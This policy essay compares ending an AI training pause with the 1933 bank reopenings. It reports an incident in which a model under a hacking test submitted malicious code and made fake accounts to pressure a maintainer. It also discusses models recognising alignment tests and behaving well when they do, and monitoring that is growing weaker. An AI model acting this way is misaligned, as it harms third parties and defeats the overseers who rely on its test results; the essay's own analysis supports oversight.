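In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR the same sort of access as employees, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's October criticism suggests that it is more independent than Gyges allows. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR, like the bank supervisors before March 1933, can identify a problem but cannot close anything down.

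Examining an AI model, unlike reading a bank's accounts, can also be dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and its usual safeguards turned off. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm, but called it serious. A pause order would therefore need rules for examiners as well as for companies.

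### When a model suspects a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a bank's loans are worth the same whether or not an inspector is looking at them, even if a dishonest banker alters the books. On 2 December AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

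Passing a test could be much less reassuring if faulty models can recognise the test, as an invented example shows. Suppose officials think that 10 models in every 100 have a dangerous fault, and a test catches 90 percent of faulty models and never fails a good one. Then 91 models pass, of which one is faulty, so a model that passes has about a 1 percent chance of being faulty, down from 10 percent before the test. Now suppose that a faulty model recognises the test 96 percent of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches only 3.6 percent of faulty models, and a model that passes still has a 9.7 percent chance of being faulty.

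If a faulty model's suspicion came and went at random, examiners who ran the test 100 times would have a 97 percent chance of catching the model at least once. Repeating the test would not help if the model picked up the same clue every time.

This is close to a worst case, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts where awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice. That share was 43 percent, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so nobody can yet say how much weight a passed test deserves.

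Monitoring after release is the second line of defence, and it is also getting weaker. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Officials could know some useful things before they ended a pause, such as whether a company had cut its training systems off from the internet. But they could not verify a model's safety the way a competent inspector with enough time could verify a bank's solvency.

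### What a licence could cover

The banks licensed in March 1933 already existed, but officials ending a halt to AI training would be licensing work on a model that nobody has built. They could examine the company's safeguards, staff and earlier models, and would have to infer the rest. A licence could expire at set points in the training so that examiners could test the unfinished model before training resumed. That would help unless the model's abilities jumped between tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes as models grow among the limits of its analysis.

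Licensing an existing service is easier, but the licence would have to name the model version and the tools it could use. A model that can only answer questions is much less dangerous than the same model with a web browser and a company's passwords.

Roosevelt's licences meant something partly because officials refused them to some banks. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so officials would find refusing any one of them as hard as keeping the Bank of America shut. If every company passed, the public would learn little from their licences.

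The companies cannot fill this gap by vouching for themselves. In October the campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic, partly for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. Amodei replied by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, including strong filters against biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these came at substantial cost. Such steps are good evidence that a company cares about safety, but they do not show that its next model is safe.

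### A staged return

Roosevelt announced dates for reopening the banks before anybody knew which ones would pass inspection. A government ending an AI pause in stages could announce conditions instead of dates, and use each stage to learn whether the next one is safe.

AI companies already do something similar. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

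An early stage can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If a model completes 100,000 tasks without a serious incident, the true rate could still be about three in 100,000, by the same arithmetic used for the 737 MAX. At that rate, a billion public tasks a day would produce 30,000 serious incidents daily. Trusted testers may also use the model for different work than the public does, and some harms take months to appear.

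Staging also depends on officials being able to go back a stage. They can withdraw a service that runs on a company's computers, but not a model that people have already downloaded.

### Developers cleared late

In 1933, banks that reopened later than others attracted fewer deposits, and an AI developer that officials cleared a month after its rivals might suffer more. Its customers can switch within minutes, and if the pause had stopped training, its rivals would have a month's head start on the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September, so a delay at the wrong moment could cost them billions.

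Companies would expect this and lobby for an early examination, and would have less reason to disclose a fault that might delay them. Officials could remove the incentive by clearing everyone on the same day. But then the safest company would have to wait for the least safe, or examiners would be under pressure to clear the last one too readily.

Publishing the reason for each delay might be better, because customers could then distinguish a company still waiting for examiners from one that had failed. Roosevelt assured depositors that all banks that reopened later had the same status as the first to open, but this did not persuade them, perhaps because they could not tell which banks were still waiting for examiners and which had failed.

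Some of the stigma of reopening late might be useful in an AI pause. The late banks were stigmatized for loans they could do little to improve in a week, but a developer could improve its safeguards a lot during a pause of several months, and the fear of being last might encourage it to start. This would work only if the order of reopening depended on what examiners found and not on which developer they examined first.

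### What could stand behind the assurance

Depositors in 1933 feared losing money, and the Reserve Banks could supply it. AI can cause financial losses too. If a model deletes a firm's records or pays the wrong person, the developer or a public fund could compensate the victim. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but only up to the value of what it owns. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for only a tenth of it, so it might take greater risks. The government could promise to cover the rest, as Roosevelt did for the Reserve Banks. But Roosevelt objected to guaranteeing deposits because careless banks would rely on the public to pay for their mistakes, and the same objection would apply to this promise.

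In 1933 the worst result of a mistaken bank licence was a large bill for the Treasury. Money cannot reverse some of the harms that people fear most from AI, such as deaths in an epidemic that a model helped to start, and it cannot make an exposed secret private again. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a warning from the US National Security Agency that hostile governments are already storing encrypted messages to read once they have the means.

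For these harms, the only useful backstop is being able to stop a model before it does damage. A company would need a named person with authority to order a shutdown and a way to cut off every copy it runs. Hospitals and power companies would need a way to manage without the model. Depositors tested the Reserve Banks' support every time they asked for cash, but nobody outside an AI company can test its off switch, so officials would have to hold unannounced drills and publish how long each one took.

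Even a reliable off switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and AISI's findings on monitoring are discouraging. When depositors trusted the Reserve Banks to supply cash, fewer of them asked for it. Confidence in an off switch may instead lead people to give AI riskier work, which would make the switch harder for the person in charge of it to use.

### The cryptography statement of 5 December

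An official ending a pause might have to withhold some of the evidence, because a detailed account of a dangerous model can help people misuse one. In the first week of December 2026, two AI companies and the American government tried to reassure the public about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private, while withholding some of the evidence.

Many people confused these weaknesses with another discovery. On 30 November Anthropic had published papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers. The papers included a theoretical attack, and anyone could read the proofs. A panel of outside cryptographers judged that the attack did not break the new US standards but expected it to improve. On 3 December NIST, the US standards agency, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in those standards.

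The other discovery concerned cryptography already in use, and the public heard about it in pieces:

| Date | Who spoke | What they told the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | The NSA | AI companies' discoveries, with quantum computing, were "a significant threat" |
| 2 December | The NSA and two other US agencies | There was no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 2 December | Eight technology companies | Organisations should adopt the newer cryptography "as soon as possible" |
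| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The discovery was new and valid, but "there is no immediate threat" |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | They had made the discoveries, which were not an immediate threat to the public |

In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, did not affect the new standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They had told the government promptly and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

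Their best evidence was a commitment to finish moving their own systems to the newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. This is expensive, and outsiders can check at least part of it. But it supports the warning more than the reassurance, because companies that saw no urgency would not rush. The NCSC kept its target of 2030 for the most important systems, and an ordinary reader could not tell which timetable matched the danger.

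The British confirmation was also less independent than it looked. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not say which algorithms were affected or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

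On 3 December, the British prime minister's office described the threat to encryption as "significant" but "not immediate", which can both be true, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Other people still filled the silence with guesses and partial briefings. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was at risk. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. On 5 December, an American official went further than any of them, promising that "Bank accounts are not being drained" and that nobody needed to hoard food.

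Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged in the days before the joint statement, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. After the statement, bitcoin rose about 3 percent, from roughly $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reported. One afternoon's trading is weak evidence, and bitcoin moves for many reasons. But its owners had a particular reason to stay nervous, because the companies had not said whether the elliptic-curve mathematics that protects their coins was affected.

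The companies may well have been right to keep the details secret, since naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look. But they were asking for trust that Anthropic had not needed for the lattice papers. Outsiders can sometimes check an attack by running the code, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explained about one of the company's July findings. When nobody can publish the code, a government could show it to a panel of named outside experts and let each publish a verdict, including any dissent. That would be stronger evidence than one agency repeating what another had told it. Examiners could use the same kind of panel for the secret parts of a report on an AI developer.

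### A specimen announcement

The author wrote the announcement below to illustrate how a president might end a halt to training. The left column is the whole speech, and the right column gives the evidence each sentence would need.

| Announcement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Six months ago the government stopped three companies from training more powerful AI. | Electricity and computing records showing that all three did stop |
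| Tomorrow one of them, Company A, may start again. | A published licence that names the training run, its maximum size and its expiry date |
| Examiners it did not choose spent ten weeks there, and you can read their report tonight, except for details that would help an attacker. | The examiners' names, who pays them, and a list of every redaction with the reason for it |
| They could not get a model in training onto the internet, and they shut one down in four minutes. | Records of repeated attempts by skilled hackers, and of drills that the company's staff did not expect |
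| They cannot tell you how the next model will behave, because nobody has built it. | Results for earlier models, including how often they suspected a test and whether it changed what they did |
| Training will therefore halt at three points, and will continue only if they agree. | Written standards for failure, fixed in advance, and a law that lets the examiners stop the run |
| We have not finished examining the other two companies. | The date each examination began, and confirmation that neither company has already failed |
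| If this company's AI costs you money, the company must repay you, and a public fund will pay if it cannot. | A law, and money that Congress has already voted (Roosevelt could only promise to ask for it) |
| No fund can bring back a life, and I do not promise that nothing will go wrong. | The examiners' list of the worst harms they considered, with their estimates of how likely each one is |
| If we stop the training again, I will tell you the same day. | A legal duty to report, since OpenAI waited about three weeks to announce its restart in October |

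The sentence about the internet would be among the easiest to support, because other experts could repeat the attempt. The promise to halt at three points would be much harder to support, because the examiners would have to decide at each point using tests that the model might recognise.

A critic could object that any speech of this kind gives false comfort. Most listeners would remember only that the President had let the company start again, much as airline passengers took approval of the 737 MAX's repair to cover the whole aircraft. The admissions might make this worse, because a speaker who admits limits sounds more trustworthy. The President would then lend his credibility to evidence like that in Anthropic's report, which METR's reviewers found far from adequate.

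But restarting without a speech would reassure people too. If training resumed quietly, people who noticed would probably assume someone had fixed the problem, and they would have no statement to hold anyone to. Listeners to the specimen speech would learn what the examiners checked and what they could not check, and critics would have several claims to test.

This reply justifies the speech only if officials have the evidence in the right-hand column. Without it, they should not give the speech and should usually extend the pause. They might still decide to end the pause because a longer one would cost too much or let a foreign rival pull ahead. If so, they should tell the public that they are accepting a risk they cannot measure, and should not call that risk low.
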